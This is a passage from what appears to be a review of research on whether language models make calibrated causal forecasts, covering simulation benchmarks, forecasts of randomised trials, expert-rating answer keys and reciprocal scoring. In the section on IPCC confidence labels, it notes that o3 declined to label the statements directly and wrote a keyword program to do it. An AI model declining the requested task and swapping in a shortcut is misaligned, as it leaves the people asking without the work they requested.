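The benchmark that Lee and colleagues released in June 2026 applies the same idea to language models. It uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. The benchmark stops each game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a report of about 300 lines on the game's state and history. The questions are about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

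Lee and colleagues ask what will happen if the game continues. They also ask conditional questions, which they call observational, and distinguish these from interventional ones. Counting outcomes across many games would answer the observational questions. To answer the interventional ones, they edit the saved game and continue running it.

The paper tried two interventions, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The gold is a large gift, since the richest civilization in the paper's sample game has 455 at turn 60.

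To measure whether models used this information, Lee and colleagues calculated an "intervention gain", the drop in Brier penalty between a forecast made without information about the change and one made with it. Both forecasts are scored against the outcome of the edited game. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a treasury will pass some level, then 70% once it is told about the gold, and the treasury does pass it. The penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a gain of 0.27. Average gains were positive for all nine models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

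A positive gain is weak evidence of causal understanding, because correcting an unrelated mistake can also produce one. Suppose an intervention has no effect, so the true probability is 60% with or without it, and the model's first estimate is 30%. If mentioning the intervention moves the estimate to 50%, the expected penalty falls by 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08, which is more than any of the reported averages.

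Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether an "if" clause alone would change its forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that altered nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. They conclude that the model responded to the content of the intervention and not just to the wording. This seems right, but its forecasts under the real switch were worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

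It is unclear how this fits with the positive gains. Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine models, so it may have done worse than they did. A model can also forecast the edited game badly and still do better than if it had ignored the edit. Lee and colleagues describe the causal part of the benchmark as a demonstration, and it does not establish that any model can predict the size of an intervention's effect.

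### A thousand replays as the answer key

Running each branch only once makes a forecast's score depend partly on chance. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The June paper suggested replaying each saved state many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. Lee and colleagues did this in a November 2026 follow-up, replaying each saved state 1,000 times.

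If the event happens in 700 of 1,000 replays, the answer key is a probability, q = 0.7. A forecast's average Brier penalty over the replays is its squared distance from q, plus a term that is the same for every forecaster. The scorer can subtract that term, so a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0 and one of 90% gets 0.04. With 1,000 replays, q is accurate to within about three percentage points, so the scorer can check a single probability, whereas a calibration test normally needs many claims. Running the replays both with and without the intervention also gives its effect on the event's probability, to within about four points.

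Replays could help with claims about the cause of a single outcome, which no randomised trial can settle. If both branches use the same random seed, the researcher sees the same run with and without the intervention. The pairing is partly arbitrary, though, because once the branches diverge, a random number that decided a battle in one may decide something else in the other.

The answer key also reflects facts that the forecaster can't see. Suppose two saved games produce identical reports, but an event has a probability of 90% in one and 50% in the other. The best forecast from the report alone is 70%, which gets a penalty of 0.04 in both cases. Honest forecasting still gives the best average score, but a perfect score may be impossible.

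Lee and colleagues used the replays to add observational questions. After a model made a forecast about a Freeciv game, they told it one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five points, models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But averaged over the models, forecasts changed by 17 points per question, while the true probabilities changed by only 7, and the revisions didn't improve the average score. In a larger version of the placebo test, with 24 models, forecasts changed by less than three points when there was no news.

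### Forecasting the effect of a vaccine

For interventional questions, the November version replaces Freeciv with Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease. Each simulated region has 5,000 people. The report gives the disease's characteristics and the number of infections up to day 20, and the language model forecasts new infections by day 40 or day 60. In the interventional version, 25%, 50% or 90% of people are vaccinated on day 21, which cuts their risk of infection per exposure by 95%.

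In the replays, the effect of vaccination depends on how infectious the disease is. With the least infectious disease, vaccinating half the population reduces the median number of new infections by day 60 from 2,824 to 494. With the most infectious, it reduces them only from 866 to 450, because 3,994 people have already caught the disease by day 20.

Nearly all the models made some use of the information about the vaccine. Of the 23 with complete answers, 22 scored better than they would have by repeating their forecasts for an unvaccinated region. But that baseline is easy to beat. On the questions without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations, which used only numbers in the report. Lee and colleagues don't give a similar baseline for the vaccinated regions. They also note that the score mixes two skills, since a model that forecasts the epidemic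 badly will also forecast the vaccinated version badly, even if it estimates the vaccine's effect perfectly.

Some yes-or-no questions in the appendix test causal confidence more directly. One of two regions has more infections on day 20, and only that region vaccinates. The model gives the probability that a named region will have more cumulative infections later. In the first set of questions, the region vaccinates 90% of people, which always reverses the order. In the second, Lee and colleagues chose coverage of 10% to 20%, just low enough for the order to stay the same. The table gives the average penalty in bits for four of the 24 models. A forecast of 50% would get a penalty of 1 bit in the first set and about 0.9 in the second.

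| Model | 90% coverage, order reverses | 10–20% coverage, order stays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.628 | 0.161 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.530 | 0.036 |
| o4-mini | 0.052 | 1.077 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1 seem to have underestimated the vaccine's effect, while o4-mini predicted that it would reverse the order even when few people received it. Of these four, only GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both sets, though some other models did too, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. Either set alone would have been misleading, because a model could get every answer in it right by always predicting a reversal or by never predicting one. Lee and colleagues leave these questions out of their main results, partly for that reason. Each set has only eight questions, and the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the table is weak evidence of what they could do at higher settings.

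### Does skill in a simulation transfer?

The main objection to this approach, which Lee and colleagues raise themselves, is that a game has fixed rules. Freeciv's computer players don't adapt as people would, and a forecaster who understands them may not understand anything else.

One way to test it is to compare models' scores in simulations with their scores on real events. Across 30 models, scores in the June version had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench, which uses real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. The November version's combined score had a correlation of 0.37 with ForecastBench, but 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, two other real-world leaderboards.

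These figures mostly show that stronger models do better at both. After adjustment for general capability, the three November correlations become −0.25, 0.59 and 0.67, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjusted correlations between simulators are also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the questions also don't involve an intervention. For the vaccination forecasts alone, the correlation with ForecastBench is 0.45 across 17 models, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.88.

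Some of the skill is specific to the game and won't help anyone forecast a real programme's effects. Lee and colleagues tested models on 206 statements about Micropolis, a city-building game that the benchmark uses for questions about rare events. Models that knew more about how the game works made better forecasts on questions with middling probabilities, even after adjustment for general capability.

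Models' errors in a simulation may carry over to the real world better than their rankings do. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile about 25% of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical data on US measles outbreaks at 20 weeks ahead. Both involve quantities that can grow quickly. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, find that more capable models make worse forecasts when growth is faster than linear and might suddenly end. A simulation can thus reveal a weakness that matters elsewhere, although this one concerns ordinary forecasts and not the effects of interventions.

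For causal claims, the harder problem is how much causal information the question provides. The Starsim prompt states how well the vaccine works, and the simulated people don't change their behaviour after receiving it. In a real vaccination campaign, both the vaccine's effectiveness and people's response to it are often disputed. A model could be well calibrated about the consequences of a known mechanism and still be bad at identifying which mechanism is at work. Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can infer them, which would bring the task closer to real causal questions. They have not yet tested whether training on simulated worlds improves forecasts about the real one.

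## Forecasting the results of randomised experiments

Unlike a simulator, which follows rules that somebody wrote, a randomised trial measures how real people respond. Forecasting a trial's result in advance is the closest real-world equivalent of answering a forecasting question about a cause that is later resolved. The trial's plan usually names the treatment, the comparison, the population, the outcome and the time of measurement, so the forecaster knows which effect to predict. Random assignment makes the result a fair, if noisy, estimate of that effect, which is enough to score a forecast. The forecaster answers before anyone has seen the result, so the forecast can't benefit from hindsight.

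Both people and language models can predict a good deal about which treatments work, but they have often overestimated the treatments' effects. Most studies have collected only best guesses, which don't show how confident the forecasters were. The main exception, a study from November 2026, found that recent models' ranges for trial results were close to calibrated.

### Human forecasters

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort online workers would put into a simple task under 15 treatments, such as different payments or comparisons with other workers. About 550 workers took part in each treatment, so the results were precise. The experts saw the results of three other treatments to give them a sense of scale.

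The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was off by 5% of the average score. Individual experts were off by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Much of each expert's error differed from the others' errors, so averaging cancelled it. Even the average of five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a single expert's forecast.

Experts with more citations, a higher rank or a paper on the topic were no more accurate than other experts, and PhD students did at least as well as professors. Online workers' forecasts were much further off because they misjudged the overall level of effort. But their average forecast put the treatments in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

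An error that is the same for every treatment does not affect the predicted difference between treatments, because it cancels when they are compared. A forecast can also get the outcome of one treatment right and the effect wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many came back. Economists predicted that 69% of wallets with no money and 66% of those with $94 would be returned. The actual rates were 39% and 66%, so the money raised returns by 27 percentage points, when the economists had predicted that it would lower them by three.

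The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their studies before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field again made no difference.

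The two studies found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope asked people how many of their 15 forecasts would fall within 100 points of the result. Among PhD students, MBA students and online workers, those who expected more hits made more accurate forecasts. On the prediction platform, more confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) attributes this to a group of overconfident forecasters, whom the platform could identify by following individuals over time. Both findings compare forecasters with one another, so they concern discrimination and don't show whether anyone was calibrated.

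Forecasts of replications come closer to a test of calibration because they are probabilities of a yes-or-no result. In the studies that Evans and colleagues collected, the forecast probability that a finding would replicate had a correlation with the outcome of 0.54 for prediction markets and 0.47 for surveys. The format of a question can also affect forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied the format of their questions in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*. Most changes made little difference, but a slider with a wider range produced higher forecasts.

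### Deriving effects from simulated respondents

Researchers usually get a forecast from a language model by having it play the participants. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, show it the text that one group in the experiment saw, and ask how this person would answer the survey question. They repeat this for many people and for every group. If average support for a policy is 58 out of 100 among the simulated people who read a message and 52 among those who didn't, the predicted effect is six points.

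In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of randomised experiments. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In an earlier version, with a slightly different set of effects, the correlation was 0.85.

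GPT-4's training data might have included some of these experiments. But the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, so memory can't explain most of the success. The researchers also had GPT-4 forecast 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

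GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes. One plausible reason is that a simulated respondent processes every word of a message, while a real one may skim it.

### How a high correlation can hide effects twice too large

This example uses invented results for five messages, in percentage points.

| Message | Measured effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
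| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 0.91, but the average prediction is four points and the average effect is two. The mean squared error is 7.2, which is worse than the 6.0 from predicting no effect for every message. The forecasts correctly identify the best message, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether any message is worth its cost.

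The error also affects probabilities. Three of the messages have predicted effects above three points, but only message 5 has an actual effect that large. A model that based its probabilities on its own predictions would give high probabilities to three claims, two of which are false.

Halving every prediction reduces the mean squared error to 0.4 and leaves the correlation at 0.91, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Model C in the first section had a similar problem, in that its probabilities were in the right order but needed relabelling. DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend shrinking human forecasts, and giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before.

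The right factor varies between settings, though. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) simulated readers' responses in an archive of experiments by the news site Upworthy. The simulated effects were 39% as large as the real ones, so halving them, which would suit the example above, would have made them less accurate. Finding the right factor requires results from similar experiments on real people.

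### Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects

Training on past experiments can make simulated participants answer more like real people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called SocSci210 from 210 experiments, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. After training on part of it, their best model's predictions for new studies matched human answers 36% more closely. This measure compares predicted answers with human ones, but a causal forecast depends on the difference between two sets of answers.

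A model can predict individual answers nearly as well as a simple regression but predict treatment effects much less accurately. Li and Ji (2026) found this with three small, older models in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment that tested 11 messages about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 points for two simple regressions trained on people's answers. The models' predicted effects were off by about nine points, compared with about four for the regressions.

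Showing the models how similar people had answered gave the most realistic individual answers, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of pro-environmental action, that error rose from 8 points to 44. This is partly because the models tied actions too closely to attitudes, so a message that changes people's beliefs will seem to change their behaviour as well. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those GPT-4o-mini simulated.

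Even calibrated probabilities can imply the wrong treatment effect. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) had models predict the probability that each participant would get vaccinated in two trials promoting COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana. In the held-out test portion of the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four open-weight models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

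The researchers then trained the same four models instead on a pilot consisting of a fifth of the trial's participants. In Sweden, the models' probabilities were well calibrated, and their squared error was 15% to 17% lower than that of a forecast that gave everyone in a group the group's vaccination rate. But the models estimated the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the 1.6-point effect that appeared by chance in the pilot.

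A model can get a good Brier score on individual outcomes and still get the effect of payment wrong. If its predicted vaccination rate for the paid group is five percentage points too low, its average penalty in that group rises by only 0.05², or 0.0025. Knowing who already favours vaccination lowers the penalty by far more. Scoring a model on individual outcomes therefore does very little to reward getting the effect right, so a test of causal calibration has to score forecasts of the effect itself.

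In Sweden, forecasting no effect for every treatment did as well as the best of the pilot-trained models, so there is no sign that the models learned anything useful about the effects. The trials can't prove that they learned nothing, however, because chance alone could make the Swedish and Ghanaian estimates miss by as much as they did.

### Correcting predictions with human data

In many of these papers, "calibration" has nothing to do with stated probabilities. It means correcting a model's estimate with data from people. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate three experiments on foreign-policy decisions, made either alone or in discussion groups. In the groups, simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. To correct the size of an effect, they used a sample of the human participants:

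corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (human effect in the sample − simulated effect in the sample)

Suppose the simulation gives an effect of ten points for everyone and nine for the people in the sample, but the real effect in the sample was four. The corrected effect is 10 + (4 − 9), or five points.

With a quarter of the human results, this correction cut the median error for the individual experiments from 0.224 to 0.112, on the experiments' own outcome scales. Most of the improvement comes from the human data. In a separate comparison using the same quarter of the human results, the mean error was 0.086 without any simulation, 0.100 with the correction, and 0.085 with a version that put only a small weight on the simulation. When the human sample overrepresented certain kinds of people, adding the simulated responses reduced the error in 41% of trials and increased it on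 average.

Batistoni and colleagues found a larger benefit in Sweden, where adding predictions from models trained on pilot data helped as much as recruiting up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did nearly as well. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when combining human data with model predictions improves precision, and offers software that divides a budget between the two.

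A correction learned from old experiments would be most useful to researchers if it worked on new ones. Persson and colleagues show that this requires the simulated answer, together with the person's characteristics, to carry all the information about how the treatment affects the real answer. The relationship between simulated and real answers must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. When they learned this relationship from human data, the correction closed the gap in the Upworthy experiments. But nobody can fully check either condition for a new intervention without testing it on people, and both conditions are hardest to defend for unfamiliar interventions, where a forecast would be most useful.

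None of these corrections makes a model better at estimating its own reliability. The margin of error on a corrected estimate comes from the human sample, and the model's output includes no confidence level.

### Forecasts of direction

Some studies test only whether a model can predict if an effect is positive or negative. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, they described the experiment's design to a GPT model and had it choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement of no relationship. It was right 78% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, but published papers seldom report null results, so a model could probably get close to 50% by ignoring the third option and guessing between the other two.

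The model answered each question several times but was not asked how confident it was. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. If it kept choosing the same wrong option, agreement between its answers would be a misleading sign of accuracy, as it sometimes was on factual questions. Many of the failures involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, so a model should be less confident on those subjects.

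### Ranges for effects that nobody has published

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on calibration because it collected ranges as well as best guesses. The table shows that collecting ranges is unusual.

| Study | Forecaster | What the forecaster provided |
|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Pope | People | Best guesses, and the number expected to be close |
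| DellaVigna and Vivalt | People | Best guesses and a rating of confidence |
| Evans and colleagues | People | Best guesses, or probabilities of replication |
| Hewitt and colleagues | GPT-4 | Simulated answers |
| Li and Ji | Three small models | Simulated answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Simulated answers |
| Chen, Hu and Lu | A GPT model | A choice of three conclusions |
| Batistoni and colleagues | Five models | A probability for each participant's outcome |
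| Vivalt | Six models | A best guess and a range for each effect |

Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all randomised trials, instead of having the models simulate participants. One question asked how much eight versions of a treatment, taken together, would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something. The models had no web access, and the results first became public in 2026, after the cutoff date of the model being tested. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

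Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so that effects on wages could be compared with effects on test scores. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers, with a median error of 0.053 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise in the trials, which no forecaster could have predicted.

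Overestimation was mild. For the three newest models, the measured effect rose by 0.86 to 0.90 SD for every 1 SD increase in the forecast (ideally, it would rise by 1 SD). In the example with five messages, the corresponding figure is 0.43.

The models also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for each result, which form an 80% interval. The prompt specified that the intervals should account for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect, so they can fairly be compared with published estimates. The intervals contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1, the oldest. They were far better calibrated than the intervals Hobor and colleagues obtained for population statistics.

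A forecaster can achieve good coverage without distinguishing between trials, however. Most effects in economics are small, so one fixed interval around a small positive number might contain about 80% of them. The models did more than this, since their errors tended to be larger where their intervals were wider. But part of that pattern may reflect the size of the trials. A trial planned for 200 participants will produce a noisier estimate than one planned for 20,000, and a model can widen its interval for the smaller trial without any insight into the treatment. Separating sampling error from uncertainty about the treatment's effect would take very large trials, which have hardly any sampling error.

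The number of papers matters more than the number of questions, because many questions come from the same trial and have correlated errors. With at most 36 papers, Vivalt could rule out 80% coverage only for GPT-5.1. The other models could still be moderately miscalibrated.

### Missing results, leaks and narrow populations

Forecasts can be scored only against trials whose results are reported. Vivalt's registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, of which 5,307 could be matched to a published result and about a tenth ended up in the main sample. Some of the rest were too vague or had no result in a comparable unit, but researchers may also have left out disappointing outcomes, which would make forecasters who overestimate effects look better calibrated than they are. Registration makes this less likely because a plan lists outcomes in advance, but researchers can still choose not to publish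 them. Models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer, so accuracy may be lower for the many trials with only a brief description.

It is harder to tell whether a model has already seen a trial's result than whether a person has. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matches the published paper but not the held-out data, where the effect was 4.7. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorised the published figure, though the match could be a coincidence. The same trial appears in OLMo 2's public training data, but OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the result, so a study's presence in the training data doesn't prove that a model has memorised it.

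Vivalt relied on cutoff dates and also asked models to report any result they recalled. The models reported none in the final sample, but did flag some in papers already excluded because of earlier disclosure. They still beat a forecast based on the other papers' average effect when Vivalt dropped up to half of the papers, starting with the best predicted. These checks matter for calibration as well as accuracy, because a model that remembers the results of old trials would be right to give narrow intervals for them, but its intervals would then be too narrow on new trials.

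Good calibration in one population may not extend to another. In the *Nature* study's main archive, American adults answered survey questions, usually soon after reading a short text. The vaccination trials used administrative records to measure what people did. Without pilot data, the models' predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 57 percentage points in Ghana and 75 in Sweden. In Ghana, vaccination depended heavily on which village a person lived in, and the participants' profiles did not show which villages would take it up. Li and Ji likewise found larger errors for actions than for attitudes. A model's record on survey experiments is therefore weak evidence about its calibration on a vaccination campaign, even though both can be scored against randomised results.

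## Expert judgement and agreement when there is no answer key

Most causal claims will never be tested in a randomised trial. For example, no government will set interest rates at random to learn what causes recessions. For such claims, researchers have tried using experts' ratings of the evidence as the answer key, paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, and rewarding answers based on how they relate to those of other people or models. These methods can encourage effort and honesty, but none of them can detect a mistake that everyone shares.

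### Matching the confidence of climate experts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, prints a confidence level after many of its findings. Its authors choose the level according to how much good evidence exists and how far experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, collected 8,094 of these statements, hid the labels and asked language models to guess them. The options were low, medium, high and very high. These are some of the results on 300 test statements:

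| Method | Share of labels matched |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small classifier trained on the other 7,794 statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Keyword program written by o3 | 40.7% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

OpenAI's o3 declined to label the whole list directly and eventually wrote a program that looked for words such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program did better than the human volunteers, so the wording of a statement partly predicts its label.

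Most models chose higher confidence levels than the experts had. Longer reasoning made this worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 3, its average confidence was 6% above the experts' without reasoning and 21% above with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each of these accuracies has a margin of error of about six points, and only one model was tested across the full range of budgets. The results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning helps, but they don't show that it generally hurts.

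Gemini may often have looked up the label instead of weighing the evidence. The IPCC's reports are public and print each label right after its statement, and Lacombe and colleagues don't describe any attempt to keep the reports out of the search results. Looking up labels is a simpler explanation for the 89.3% than their conclusion that access to evidence matters more than reasoning.

The same paper includes a more clearly causal test, based on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 66.9% of these classifications without reasoning and 62.4% with reasoning.

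"Overconfident" here means more confident than the experts, not wrong too often. "High confidence" has no fixed probability, and the study doesn't measure how often statements with that label are true. A model that matches the labels perfectly will be as miscalibrated as the experts. In the 1990s, for example, many doctors recommended hormone therapy after menopause partly because women who took it had less heart disease. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found no such protection. A model trained to match medical opinion in 1995 would have learned to be as confident as those doctors that hormone therapy protects against heart disease.

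### Ratings of medical evidence

Medicine has a more explicit procedure for rating evidence, called GRADE. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems in five areas: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias. If patients in most trials of a painkiller knew which treatment they were taking, and the trials' results were also inconsistent, reviewers might lower the rating two levels, from high to low.

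The procedure still leaves room for judgement. For *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a 2026 overview of treatments for swallowing problems after a stroke, two reviewers rated all the evidence again instead of reusing the GRADE ratings in earlier reviews, because those reviews might have applied the criteria with different strictness.

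Several studies have tested language models on risk of bias, one of GRADE's five areas. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), the models' accuracy depended on whose ratings were used as the answer key. For one version of the assessment, the models' overall ratings matched 57.5% of the ratings in Cochrane reviews, which are widely used summaries of medical evidence, and 65% of the ratings by the study's own reviewers. For selective reporting of results, the figures were 73.8% and 93.8%. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from disagreement between the two groups of experts.

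In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025), ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on overall risk of bias more often than some reviewers agree with one another, but less often than the roughly 80% at the top of the published range for human agreement. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025) found only slight to fair agreement between Claude 2, an older model, and Cochrane. Some of the disagreements were about how much a known problem mattered, such as patients knowing which treatment they received. Collecting several independent ratings instead of a single expert label would show how much experts disagree on such questions.

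A GRADE rating describes how far to trust the available studies, not how likely the treatment is to work. A claim with few good studies can still be very likely to be true if its mechanism is well understood. To turn ratings into probabilities, researchers would have to measure how often later, larger trials confirm claims with each rating.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring to give forecasters a reason to work hard on questions that will never resolve. They recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person an amount that falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median.

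Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. Agreement on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone.

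To rule out the lazy outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the careful work, that the others know at least one person will do it, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the careful work themselves. This explains why forecasters would put in effort, but Karger and colleagues take for granted that careful people converge on the truth.

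Their formal model also leaves out shared information, which can change the best strategy. Suppose all the forecasters have read a study estimating that a tutoring programme raises scores by ten points, and each has equally reliable private evidence. A forecaster whose own evidence suggests four points should believe seven. But if the others report honestly, their average will fall between the truth and the published ten, so this forecaster expects it to be 8.5 and should say 8.5 to match it. If the others make the same adjustment, the best forecast becomes 9.25, and further adjustments bring everyone to ten. If all the forecasters cared equally about being right and matching the others, this one would end up at eight.

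Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem: a forecaster ignores a useful fact that the other group probably hasn't seen. They propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But a larger team doesn't help if the published study is flawed, because the added members have read the same study.

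### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In the first test, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups and told each group that prizes would depend on either Brier-type scoring against the real outcomes, closeness to the forecasts of an expert panel, or chance. The scores below are standardised squared errors. Zero is the chance group's average, and lower is better.

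| Basis for prizes | Median score, best guess | Median score, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to expert panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against real outcomes, and both did better than no incentive. Participants also gave 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and across the full set of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes.

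The second column is little use for judging calibration, however, because the measure penalises honest uncertainty. It adds up the squared distances between the percentiles and the outcome. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone whose percentiles are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a penalty of 1,125. Someone who answers 80 for all five gets a penalty of only 125, despite being completely certain of the wrong temperature. The reciprocal group may have forecast worse, or may just have given wider ranges.

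None of these questions was causal. The test had to use questions with answers, so it supports the claim that people work as hard under reciprocal scoring, but it does not show whether they are as accurate about effects that nobody will observe. The conditions were also favourable, because participants knew that the panel members had excellent records.

The second test was about causal effects. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The difference between the two estimates gave each policy's predicted effect. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to be the most effective option, preventing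 more than 40,000 deaths in 2020, and they ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last for that year.

The high correlations show that the two teams thought alike, which the method rewards. Both had access to the same epidemiological models and news. One part of their forecasts did resolve, and it was too low. The median forecast of deaths without new policies was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 by the end of September 2021. Subtracting one forecast from another partly cancels this kind of error, but a larger epidemic also leaves more deaths for a policy to prevent.

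Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later studies. Those studies agreed that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The policies in those studies were often less strict, so this comparison can't settle who was right. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes changed their answers, by about 15% on average.

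### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for giving answers close to other people's, while peer prediction rewards them for giving answers that help predict other people's. Under peer prediction, people therefore get no reward for agreeing on something that everyone expected.

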